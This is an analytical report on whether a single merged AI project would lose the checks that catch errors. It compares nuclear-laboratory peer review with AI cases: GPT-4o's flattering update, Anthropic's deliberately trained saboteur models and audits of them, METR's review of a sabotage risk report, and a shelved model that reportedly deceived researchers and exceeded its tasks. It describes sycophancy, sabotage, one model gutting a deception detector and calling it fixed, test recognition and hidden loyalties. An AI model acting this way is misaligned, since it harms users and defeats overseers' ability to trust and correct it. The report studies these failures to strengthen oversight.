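| Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process | The other design laboratory | Simulate the weapon with their own models | Director of the laboratory responsible for the weapon |
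| Dual validation team | The other design laboratory | Make their own calculations and pursue their own experiments | The laboratory responsible for the weapon, with a summary in its director's report |

GAO found that members of the laboratories' red teams could interview employees without telling managers in advance, which some of OpenAI's embedded assessors cannot do. But the teams had no budget of their own and could not run experiments or collect data. Los Alamos showed its red team's findings only to its director and senior weapons managers, while the other two laboratories shared theirs more widely.

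The U.S. Code requires red teams but leaves dual validation teams, which are a stronger check, to the discretion of the official in charge of the programme. The laboratories tried something close to dual validation in 1996 and 1997, when two teams separately examined the design, test history and inspection records of the same warhead. Smaller reviews that people found less cumbersome replaced the exercise.

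The Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process, which began in 2008, is a compromise. When Los Alamos is responsible for a weapon, a team at Livermore runs its own simulations and reports to the director of Los Alamos, who weighs the findings and the design team's reply when writing the annual letter. The National Academies attribute the process's success partly to low stakes, since no funding depends on the result and neither laboratory wins or loses. The disadvantage is that the reviewers report only to the director, who also chooses which issues they examine.

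The government has sometimes moved responsibility for a weapon from one laboratory to the other. In 2001 it asked Livermore to refurbish a cruise-missile warhead that Los Alamos had designed, so Livermore had to review the whole design. Los Alamos then reviewed Livermore's work several times. Transferring a weapon costs more than using a red team, but it gives the receiving laboratory a practical reason to understand every detail, because that laboratory will be responsible for the weapon afterwards.

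### What the National Academies found in 2015

The committee judged peer review at the three laboratories "healthy and robust" but design competition "not robust". Each laboratory estimated that it took part in about 800 reviews of weapons or weapons science a year. At the two design laboratories, roughly 400 of these were entirely internal, 200 included people from elsewhere in the weapons programme, and 200 included people from outside it.

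Los Alamos and Livermore can usefully review each other's work because they use different computer programs and physics models. When their simulations agree, both laboratories have more reason to trust the answer, and when they disagree, staff try to find out why. For example, the laboratories had long disagreed about how plutonium behaves under pressure because they had derived their descriptions of it in fundamentally different ways. By checking how well each description fitted the data, they resolved some of the disagreements and reduced the uncertainty in both sets of simulations.

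The National Academies found that the laboratories had held no full design competition since 1992. Within a decade or so, neither would have anyone left with hands-on experience of designing or testing a nuclear weapon. The committee recommended regular competitions in which the laboratories would build prototypes that never entered the arsenal. It expected critics to object that this could encourage an arms race. Ambrose (2016) reports that members of Congress heard arguments on both sides at a hearing the following January. An AI project that kept a second team only for reviewing would face the same loss of hands-on experience, probably sooner, because the skills change much faster.

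One attempt at competition, in the 2000s, had gone badly. The laboratories drew up rival designs for a replacement warhead, and each criticised the other's in a large meeting attended by officials who would help decide the outcome. The criticism improved both designs but left deep resentment between the laboratories and mistrust of the officials, both of which persisted in 2015. Congress cancelled the programme before anyone built a prototype. The committee wanted the engineers in future to exchange criticisms, and have a chance to answer them, before officials saw the results.

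The two laboratories cooperated well when a review stayed private and badly when it helped to choose a winner. Elon Musk's scheme for testing rivals' AI models would be closer to the second kind of review, because a competitor's complaint could bring in the government. But private criticism is easier to ignore. The committee heard of cases where the Air Force or Navy did not make the changes reviewers recommended, perhaps because of the cost.

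### Few published errors

The published list of mistakes the laboratories have caught is short, given how many reviews they carry out. The National Academies acknowledged that few reviews had led to a major change of course.

In the clearest case of an error, Sandia staff made a mathematical mistake in analysing a safety signal, and the laboratory's internal reviews missed it. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had never worked on weapons systems, found it, and the US Air Force made changes to reduce the problem. In another case, Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about how much ageing affects plutonium. Someone with experience of nuclear fuel, but none of weapons, suggested a method that both laboratories adopted.

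In both cases the useful idea came from someone outside all three laboratories. A second laboratory cannot be relied on to catch every error, because after decades in the same programme its staff share many of the first laboratory's assumptions. The committee also warned that reviewers who are too close to a technology can miss its subtle weaknesses.

The committee gave two innocent explanations for the short list. The laboratories' staff are very good and usually get things right, and designers often notice their own mistakes while preparing for a review. The second is persuasive because Anthropic's staff similarly found the fourth break-in by Claude while preparing material for METR.

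The committee also looked for problems that reviews had missed and found no clear examples. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because without test explosions a missed fault may never be discovered. The laboratories would find some faults when they take apart and inspect randomly chosen weapons each year, but a mistake in the simulation of an explosion would not be visible in a dismantled warhead. The committee also relied heavily on examples the laboratories had supplied, and some of its members had taken part in one of the military reviews it praised.

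### What the two laboratories share

The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, funds both Los Alamos and Livermore. If it wanted reassuring answers, both laboratories would feel pressure to give them. It has also worried that they might overstate problems. GAO reports that the agency told the laboratories not to use their assessments to argue for particular upgrades or new facilities, presumably because a laboratory that finds a problem can ask for money to solve it.

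The two laboratories also work under the same secrecy rules. By law, the annual reports can go to the president and Congress only in classified form, so an outsider cannot recalculate a result as Epoch AI did with DeepMind's scaling formula. Congress receives the laboratories' conclusions but has few people able to check them.

Beginning in 2001, the laboratories also developed a shared framework for judging weapons, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006). For each factor critical to a weapon's performance, staff calculate the margin, which is how far the factor is from the point of failure, and compare it with the uncertainty in that calculation. Suppose a factor must be at least 100, and a laboratory calculates that it is 130, give or take 10. The margin is 30, three times the uncertainty, which looks safe. But if both laboratories relied on an old measurement that made the answer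 25 too high, the true margin would be 5, and both would still report 30. The framework also uses a common "watch list" of critical factors, so both laboratories could overlook anything missing from it.

The two laboratories also share much of their data. Both check their simulations against records of nuclear tests from before 1992, and federal law requires that each have full access to all weapons data so that it can review the other's work properly. Sharing data makes the reviews better informed but less independent.

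In 2015 the two laboratories still used different computer programs, but the government was encouraging them to share programs and methods of analysis, and many staff had moved from one laboratory to the other. Some observers worried that the two were becoming too alike. The committee recommended that they keep using different approaches, which would preserve most of Livermore's value as a checker. Two teams inside a merged AI project would need such a rule from the beginning, because they would probably start with the same training software, data and automatic graders.

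## What the labs' own testers caught and missed

A merged AI project that kept no second team would rely mostly on its internal red team. That protects people only if the testers find a fault, someone has the authority to stop the release because of it, and people outside the organisation hear about it, since otherwise nobody can tell whether managers listened. Several episodes at OpenAI and Anthropic since 2025 show that a company can do one of these and fail at another.

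### The GPT-4o update that "felt" slightly off

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people, encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced their anger and doubts. By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see from user feedback and their own monitoring that something was wrong. They changed the model's instructions late that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

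OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to the final stage of training, in which developers score a model's answers and adjust the model to produce more answers that score well. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the new score weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery. Each change in the update had looked like an improvement when staff tested it separately.

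OpenAI ran four kinds of check before the launch.

| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | None of them measured flattery |
| Safety tests | Nothing that blocked the launch | They mostly covered help for malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the model | People often like flattery |
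| Conversations with expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | Managers gave more weight to the other results |

The user trial was hardly an independent check, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then included them among the trial's measures. A model that had learned to flatter would do well on both. The expert testers judged by something other than users' approval, which is probably why only they noticed anything.

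But their warning was vague. None of them explicitly named flattery, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but nobody had yet turned that work into a test that a new version had to pass. Managers went with the good numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

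A rough calculation shows why the good numbers should not have reassured them. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault, and that expert testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. If they feel uneasy about an update, the chance that it has a serious fault is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.27), or 23%. A good result in the user trial should lower that figure only if faulty updates usually do worse in the trial than sound ones, and a flattering model probably does better. A 23% chance of a serious fault may not justify cancelling an update, but it easily justifies taking a few days to find out what is bothering the testers.

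The testers also had no power to insist on those few days. OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but the company used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. After the episode, it promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if the evidence came from testers' impressions and user trials looked good.

A promise to act on every warning could matter as much as better testing. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's assumed figures, an internal red team that shares the first team's tools finds 24% of the missed faults. If managers act on only half of its warnings, the company fixes 12%. Either giving the red team entirely separate tools or making every warning binding would raise this to 24%. The drawback of binding warnings is that testers will sometimes feel uneasy about a model that is fine.

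OpenAI withdrew the model before telling the public about the testers' concerns. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback, and did not mention that anyone had raised a concern. The programmer Simon Willison called that post "relatively thin". On 2 May OpenAI published a fuller account, including its decision to overrule the testers, and Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, compared it to a good engineering report on a system failure.

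A rival would have had little chance to help, because OpenAI expected the changes to be subtle and did not announce them in advance. A competitor would have had to notice them over a weekend, when millions of users were already complaining about the compliments or enjoying them. Competition may have made the mistake more likely, since companies compete for users' approval. In the same month, Meta customised a version of Llama 4 to appeal to Chatbot Arena's voters.

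Anthropic's testers missed a related fault in Claude Opus 4, which went on sale that May. Before the launch, they briefly checked how the model responded to simulated users with delusions, and were largely reassured because it gently contradicted them. Anthropic (2025) reports that a larger investigation after the launch found that the model became less reliable when the user kept insisting. The testers' earlier conversations had been too short to reveal this. Anthropic then changed the model's instructions and the training of later models.

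### The saboteurs Anthropic trained to test its auditors

LIGO's leaders tested their analysts by hiding a false signal in the data, and Anthropic has tested its auditors in a similar way. Before releasing a model, the company's staff carry out an alignment audit, a search for hidden goals, deception and other signs that the model is not trying to do what its developer wants. To find out whether the audit works, they need a model they know has such a problem.

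In two exercises in 2025, Anthropic's researchers studied a model they had trained to have a hidden objective. The training used fabricated documents describing biases in the program that scores a model's answers during training. Auditors found the planted behaviour, and Anthropic took this as evidence that its audit of Opus 4 would have caught a dangerous goal.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged that evidence weak. The planted behaviour was broad, common, surprising and easy to trigger, so METR did not find it remarkable that people and AI agents had discovered it, especially if they could look at the training data. An auditor with that access might come across the fabricated documents. A company's staff can search its training data, but customers and most outside evaluators cannot, so a result that depends on this access does little to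 show what an outsider would find. METR worried more that a rarer or subtler fault would escape even auditors with every kind of access.

A later experiment used models that behaved much more like a real threat. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They told a copy of the model to commit sabotage and recorded what it did. They then removed the instruction and the model's private reasoning from the records, and trained new copies on what was left. For one saboteur they also wrote documents describing a world in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing the company commit serious safety violations. Two other versions, trained without any sabotage, served as controls.

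An AI agent then audited all five models with the settings Anthropic uses before a real launch, producing about 2,100 test conversations. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in the real audits, had two hours to identify the saboteurs from the results. He classified all five models correctly, which random guessing would achieve one time in 32. He estimated a probability above 97% that each saboteur was trying to harm the company, and below 50% for each innocent model.

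In one conversation, a simulated employee asked a model to repair a program that kept crashing. The program searched AI systems' output for signs of deception. The model emptied the program's list of suspicious phrases, so that it would find nothing, and reported that the program was fixed.

The agent did much worse without Bowman. Its summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, the one trained to do as much damage as possible. The other two were just as incriminating in particular conversations, which the agent usually flagged, but those conversations barely changed the averages. Suppose a saboteur scores 10 for misbehaviour in 20 of 2,100 conversations and 2 in all the others. Its average is 2.08, compared with 2.00 for an innocent model that always scores 2. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores. OpenAI's staff had similarly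 found the fault in their jailbreak grader by reading the answers it marked as failures.

Treutlein and colleagues point out that the innocent models behaved worse than the Claude models Anthropic sells, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. If the innocent models had behaved as well as those models, the average scores would have been enough to identify the saboteurs. But they also note that the saboteurs misbehaved in some programming work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them.

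The most serious limitation is that nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. Even so, Bowman missed some clues. When researchers had one saboteur continue the words "The next time I'm deployed", it wrote that it planned to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. An audit that depends on one experienced person reading the right conversations can work well, but it would be hard to scale up, and that person would find no bad behaviour in the conversations of a model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test.

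### One risk report and two reviews

The pilot sabotage risk report allows the most direct comparison between internal and outside reviewers, because both examined the same document at about the same time. In it, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4 helping to cause a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible. The report covers nine ways this might happen, such as the model stealing its own weights, tampering with safety research or corrupting the training data of its successors. Bowman, its lead author, writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025) that the work took about six months and required information from hundreds of people.

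The internal reviewers, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, were from Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. Bowman says the team had all the information the authors had, checked the facts and did its own analysis of many of the results. METR, which had no financial relationship with Anthropic, received the unredacted report and could ask questions of many parts of the company. Both sets of reviewers agreed that the risk was very low but questioned some of the arguments and evidence.

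METR's questions also led Anthropic to discover a factual error. Anthropic's case relied partly on the model's written reasoning. If Opus 4 could not plan anything complicated without writing the plan down, staff and monitoring programs had a good chance of noticing it. But that argument weakens if training has penalised the model for writing down harmful thoughts, because it may have learned to leave them out while still acting on them. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or reject, including that there had been no such penalties. Anthropic first replied that the training pressure on the model's reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

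Anthropic revised parts of the report and acknowledged that its staff had misunderstood one another about this training, which it discovered only because METR had asked. It had already been moving away from this kind of training in newer models, and said that METR's questions had sped up some of those changes. The mistake had survived both months of research for the report and an internal review by people with the same information. Access to information does not help much if nobody thinks to doubt it. METR's staff were not used to taking Anthropic employees' word, and they asked for a written answer and then for the evidence behind it.

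There is no equally specific public example of something that only the internal team found. Bowman says only that the team disagreed with some of the report's framing. Its review may have been just as useful, because an internal reviewer can correct a draft in conversation without leaving a record. Anthropic's own staff also found faults that an outsider would have struggled to see. While preparing the report, they realised that a file permissions problem nobody had been tracking mattered to two or three of the nine routes to catastrophe. During training, they had noticed that some early versions of Opus 4 sometimes imitated a deceptive AI from Anthropic's published research, probably because the transcripts had ended up in the training data. They added measures that largely stopped it.

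METR's review improved the report in other ways too. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Two of the remaining significant issues were that the model might hide a bad motive by habit, without reasoning about hiding it, and that it might recognise tests without saying so. METR thought both unlikely to be dangerous in a model as limited as Opus 4.

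The two reviews' agreement about the risk is weaker evidence than agreement between ATLAS and CMS would be. Both teams relied mainly on tests that Anthropic had designed and run, and METR had read a draft of the internal review before finishing its own. METR also had limited means of checking what Anthropic told it. It could interview employees privately, to see whether their accounts matched the official answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. Anthropic shared its internal review again in 2026, when METR (2026) assessed the sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6.

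Neither review could have stopped a release. Opus 4 had been on sale since May 2025, and Anthropic published the report and reviews on 28 October. By then it had also released Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which the report does not cover, partly because they were better at recognising tests. Anthropic's policy did not yet require such a report for a model as capable as Opus 4, so the company was practising for a decision it expected to face later.

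Anthropic kept outsiders well informed. It published both reviews, including their criticisms, and marked each place where it had removed text from the report. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement that let Anthropic check METR's review before publication, but Anthropic changed nothing. METR thought the removals from the report were reasonable and agreed that some of the missing details could have helped Anthropic's competitors.

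### The model OpenAI decided not to release

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, expecting it to be much better at working without human help. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the new model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes its explanation that the model had fallen slightly short on safety. In internal tests, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

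In April 2025, OpenAI would mainly have recorded a bad result on a deception test to track progress. Seventeen months later, it stopped the release of what would have been its best model, partly because of the model's deception and disobedience. This is good evidence that OpenAI's testers had gained influence since the GPT-4o episode.

The decision was easier than it might have been. OpenAI's customers already had new models, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators employee-like access sixteen days earlier, so a release that went badly would have been especially embarrassing. The testers were also looking for deception, so they had tests for it. A fault like GPT-4o's flattery is a harder case, because nobody has written a test for it and the only warning is an expert's unease.

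Outsiders learned that OpenAI had shelved the model but learned very little about why. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, relies on The New York Times, and Gangwar relies on The Wall Street Journal. Much of the public account therefore comes from two newspapers and a short confirmation by the company. None of these accounts gives the test scores, how far the model fell short, or whether earlier models had met the same standard. Gray Swan later found that GPT-6.2 Astra, the next version OpenAI released, cheated less than any other model it tested. This would be consistent with a successful fix, but Gray Swan tested models that customers can buy, so it has no GPT-6.1 result for comparison.

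We can't calculate a success rate for internal red teams from cases like these. A company that finds a fault early usually repairs it and says nothing, so the public record omits many successes. It also omits every failure that nobody has noticed yet. GPT-4o's flattery became public because millions of people could see it, but a model that quietly did poor safety research inside its developer might never be noticed.

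### Which of the three conditions competition supplies

Competition helps find faults, though mostly indirectly. Rivals produce differently trained models and separately written tests, and these exposed the error in OpenAI's jailbreak grader. But ordinary users found the fault in GPT-4o, and a nonprofit found the one in Anthropic's risk report. A merged developer could keep both kinds of checker if it sold its models widely and let evaluators question its staff. The rivals' models and tests would be harder to replace.

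Competition does not give testers the authority to stop a release. No rival could have delayed GPT-4o's update, and a company that holds a model back risks losing customers to competitors that do not. OpenAI's managers overruled their testers because users liked the model, and a company competing for users will find that persuasive. A merged developer would have less commercial reason to hurry, but its testers would not automatically have a veto, and its managers could be just as attached to a schedule set by a government. The testers' power has to come from a rule such as the one OpenAI adopted after the GPT-4o update, from a regulator, or from fear of lawsuits.

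Competition has a mixed effect on what outsiders learn. Companies redact more because they fear helping competitors. But rivals are also outsiders, and they have the skill to understand a fault and can publish it without the developer's permission. Lynch and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, could publish all their transcripts of Gemini interfering with an experiment because anyone can buy access to Gemini.

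Rivals can check only the models they can use. Nobody outside OpenAI could buy GPT-6.1 Astra, so competition gave the public no way to check the company's account of it. The same is true of models that companies build for their own research and never sell. For those, the public depends on the internal red team and on whatever an embedded evaluator is free to publish.

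## Proposals for a single AI project and the checks each would keep

A merged project might not sell any of its frontier models, so the checks that survived would depend on how governments designed it. The main proposals differ a great deal on this, and one would add a developer instead of merging any. Most are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at nearly all mental work.

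### The four main designs

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed the strictest design in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. An international treaty would give MAGIC the sole right to develop advanced AI. Governments would make cloud-computing companies block everyone else's training runs above a limit, tentatively set at 10^24 operations. That is about three times what GPT-3 took to train but under 3% of what the largest Llama 3 model took, so nobody else could build anything close to a frontier model.

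MAGIC's computers would not be connected to the internet. Its scientists would work in separate compartments and could go to prison for breaking their non-disclosure agreements. The project would vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists in member countries, because a method that makes a small model more capable might also make the largest models more dangerous. *Taking control*, a policy paper from the same year, describes similar security and suggests that MAGIC could develop its own evaluations.

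The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI the first of its 32 recommendations in November 2024, MeriTalk reports. The Commission wanted the government to sign long-term contracts with leading AI companies and give their work top priority in defence supply, but it did not ask the companies to merge.

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, has endorsed the European idea of a CERN for AI. *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a laboratory that would give leading researchers ample resources and let them direct their own work. Pataki and Reddel, who work at the centre, put the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion. The laboratory would have no monopoly. According to the centre's *CERN for AI*, Europe needs it because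 no single European government or company can afford to compete in large AI models.

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar think Intelsat, the international organisation that built and owned the global satellite communications network, is a better precedent than the Manhattan Project or CERN because most uses of AGI will be commercial. They make this case in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

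MacAskill gave a detailed version in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Nine founding countries, led by the United States, would hire one or more existing companies and pay for training runs three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Anyone else in a member country would need permission to train a model with more than 10^27 operations, a thousand times MAGIC's limit.

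The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four of the nine founders could block a deployment. MacAskill's list of major decisions does not include who tests the models or whether the testers may publish, so the United States could settle both questions alone unless the members wrote them into the project's safety policy, which also needs a two-thirds vote.

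### Which checks would remain

The table covers five kinds of check. A comparison system is a model of similar ability that someone else trained in a different way. Many entries are inferences because the proposals deal mainly with ownership, security and money.

| Check | MAGIC | Manhattan-like programme | CERN for AI | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second developer | No | Yes, if several companies win contracts | Yes, it adds one | Only if the project hires two companies |
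| Public models | Weak ones from other developers | Probably, though perhaps not the best | Probably, since it would compete in the market | Yes, if the members vote to deploy them |
| Published methods | Only after vetting | Probably fewer than now | Probably, if it follows CERN's habits | The project would own the work and decide |
| Outside evaluators with a right to publish | No | Doubtful under military secrecy | Depends on its rules | The United States could decide |
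| Comparison system | Only much weaker models | Yes, while the companies stay separate | Yes, American and Chinese models | Only models below the limit |

Even MAGIC would allow some replication. DeepMind corrected OpenAI's scaling law with about 400 runs, the largest of which took at most 5 × 10^22 operations. That is a twentieth of MAGIC's limit, so a university could legally repeat the work. The university could not check the project's own large experiments unless the project published them.

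Isolation would also remove ordinary users, who were the first to expose GPT-4o's flattery. Hausenloy and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive as saying that some of a model's abilities emerge only after a million people have used it. They take this as a reason to distrust current models and to build ones whose limits are provable. If MAGIC succeeded in building such models, it would need fewer users to find their faults. Until then, it would be working with models like today's without those users.

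### What governments had done by December 2026

No government is known to have merged its frontier developers or given one project exclusive rights. The Genesis Mission, led by the Energy Department, is the American programme that officials most often compare to the Manhattan Project. It uses AI to speed up scientific research. Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, reports that federal agencies committed over $5 billion to 278 projects in July. The mission spreads its work across many institutions instead of concentrating it. Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026) counts 342 participants, including 157 companies and 142 universities.

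In late September the White House issued an executive order on "super intelligence" alongside its accord with the AI companies. The vice president said the administration preferred working with the companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Five days later President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force under the director of national intelligence whose members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its purpose is to keep America ahead in AI, and the announcement did not make it a laboratory.

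Part-ownership has come closer to official policy than a merger has. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that in June Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies in which the government might take shares. OpenAI would donate some of its shares to a public fund, while Anthropic was staying out. The companies would remain rivals under such a plan, but the government's AI testers would be judging products in which their employer had a financial interest.

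The journalist Spencer Ackerman went further and argued for public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes such calls and treats them as a familiar reaction to any powerful new technology.

Europe has moved towards a CERN for AI on a much smaller scale. The French presidency announced the European Future AI Lab (EFAI) on 2 December 2026 in *L'Europe lance EFAI*. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives its initial funding as over €1 billion, from public and private sources, with work due to start in the second quarter of 2027. A billion euros would be about 3% of Pataki and Reddel's estimate. A contributor to Science Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* had already complained that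 the Commission's earlier efforts fell far short of a real CERN for AI.

EFAI is unlikely to match the leading American models on that budget. It could still be a useful checker, because repeating experiments and testing other people's models cost far less than training a frontier model. Epoch AI, for example, corrected DeepMind's formula using one chart and a web browser.

### Whether extra time would catch more mistakes

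The best argument for a single project is that rivals find faults too late. In most of the AI cases since 2020, outsiders saw a result only after publication or a model only after its release. This delay does limited harm when the mistake is in a scaling law, but a model that could escape its developer's control might do so during training, before any competitor had seen it.

Racing also shortens developers' own tests. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether a merger is wise, but points out that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its own safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A single project could set one threshold for stopping and would have no domestic competitor. MacAskill thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be extremely valuable.

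A merger might not provide the extra time. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) warns that a Western merger could prompt China to speed up. If politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would also find it hard to order a pause.

Extra time and an independent second team also catch different faults. In the earlier example, a model has 100 faults. The team's automatic grader wrongly passes 11 of them, and the team misses another 9 through its own mistakes. With unlimited time the team might find all 9, but the 11 would remain. A second team with separate tools and no extra time would leave about 4 faults. Having both would leave about 2. On these invented figures, the second team helps more than the extra time, provided it examines the model before the model does any damage.

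On error-catching, Forethought mainly worries that a merger would leave fewer people with both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. Competitors have reasons to scrutinise one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. One danger is a "secret loyalty", a hidden tendency in a model to favour its developers or some small group. Anthropic's auditors could find planted saboteurs because their employer wanted them found. If a project's leaders had planted a secret loyalty themselves, their own red team would be poorly suited to look for it.

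A merged project could write outside checks into its rules, but Forethought objects that these would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to abandon. Forethought considers it very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad. It leans against one, mostly because a merger would concentrate power, but says it could be wrong if governments cannot regulate a race or protect several projects from theft.

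### Why more developers could mean more accidents

One critic of Forethought's note compared building AGI to drawing balls from an urn in which some balls represent catastrophes. More projects mean more draws. If each project independently has a 5% chance of producing a disastrous system, five projects have a 23% chance of producing at least one.

One of the note's authors answered that more projects also mean more attempts at a solution. If each project independently has a 40% chance of learning how to make such systems safe, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 40% with one project to 92% with five.

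Both calculations assume that the projects succeed or fail independently. Companies that train their models in similar ways and share the same blind spots would tend to succeed or fail together, which moves both figures back towards those for a single project. The disagreement then depends on how much one success is worth. A solution helps everyone only if the company that finds it shares it, and the critic doubted that companies would give valuable methods to competitors. A disaster can spread without anyone's cooperation. This difference strengthens the critic's case, and it matters more as models become more dangerous.

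The two also discussed whether customers punish bad behaviour. In 2025 people kept using models that sometimes lied to them, because those models were more capable. The author agreed that this was a reason to expect less from market pressure, but doubted that a typical government project would do much better. The author still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

### What the substitutes would cost

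Designers of a single project could try to replace the checks it removes.

| Substitute | Money | Secrecy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate teams | High, since each needs its own large training runs | A second set of staff and models to protect | Each team trains a smaller model |
| Board with a veto | Low | A few more people with clearance | A vote at every major stage |
| Auditors inside the project | Low | More people with access, and reports that need redaction | Little delay if they work alongside the staff |
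| Open data | Very low | High, since foreign rivals can use it too | Little delay |

Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a central project could slow safety research, and offer as an alternative a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. Dividing a project among several teams leaves each with less computing power. If five equal companies merged into one team, that team would have five times the computing power each company had before. If they formed two equal teams instead, each would have half as much as the single team, but still two and a half times what each company had.

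A second team also gives spies another target. If thieves had a 50% chance of stealing the models of one large project, and a 33% chance against each of two smaller teams, the chance of at least one theft would rise to 55%. The real figures are unknown, and the increase would be larger if the smaller teams were no harder to steal from than the large one. The teams would also need a rule to keep their methods separate, like the one proposed for Los Alamos and Livermore.

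**A board with a veto.** Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to create a civilian board of technical experts that could forbid a training run or the internal use of a model. Staff would have to present a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) before training, before its final stage, before using the model internally, and each time they wanted to give it more access. Any member of staff could also halt a training run at once, but extending the halt beyond about an hour would require senior approval. OpenAI's testers had no comparable power when GPT-4o "felt" slightly off to them, though an hour would not have been enough to find out why.

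The board would give warnings some force, but it would be judging evidence the project had produced about itself. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. The board would therefore have to refuse permission repeatedly to a project the government had created in order to move fast. She suggests recruiting members from METR and similar organisations, which makes sense, but each expert who joined would leave fewer people to check the project from outside.

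**Auditors inside the project.** Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a special inspector general, a federal watchdog for a single programme. Inspectors general work on better terms than most AI evaluators do now. They have a legal right to see records and can subpoena documents, whereas Anthropic can ask METR to leave. The Defense Department's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, and the reports must become public within 60 days, except for material that could harm national security.

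The weakness is that the president can dismiss inspectors general, and in January 2025 Trump removed more than a dozen at once. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests modelling the audit team on Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. That team reviewed the company's sabotage risk report but missed the mistake about training that METR's questions exposed, so a project that relied on such a team would still need an outside reviewer.

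**Open data.** Publishing experimental results is the easiest substitute, and it was enough for outsiders to correct both DeepMind's scaling formula and BICEP2's signal. It is also the hardest to reconcile with a secret project. A compromise would be to publish results after a year or two. DeepMind's mistake stood for two years even though the evidence was public, so outsiders could still make such corrections under this delay, but they would come even later.

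Forethought also describes designs that fall between one project and several. A central project could do only the early stages of training and the safety tests, then let private companies adapt its models and sell them. Many companies would test the resulting models, but every model could inherit the faults of the one it was adapted from. Another design would require the leading developer to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power of its best one. Outsiders could then inspect those models, but not the strongest one.

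The design that would lose the fewest checks keeps several companies and requires a central body to approve each much larger training run. All five checks in the earlier table could survive, and the body could slow a race when its tests gave it reason to. The urn critic replied that rules this strict are really centralisation. For catching errors, that label matters less than whether different companies still train their own models and employ their own testers. The drawback is that the companies would still race up to each limit, and one body's tests would decide who could pass it.
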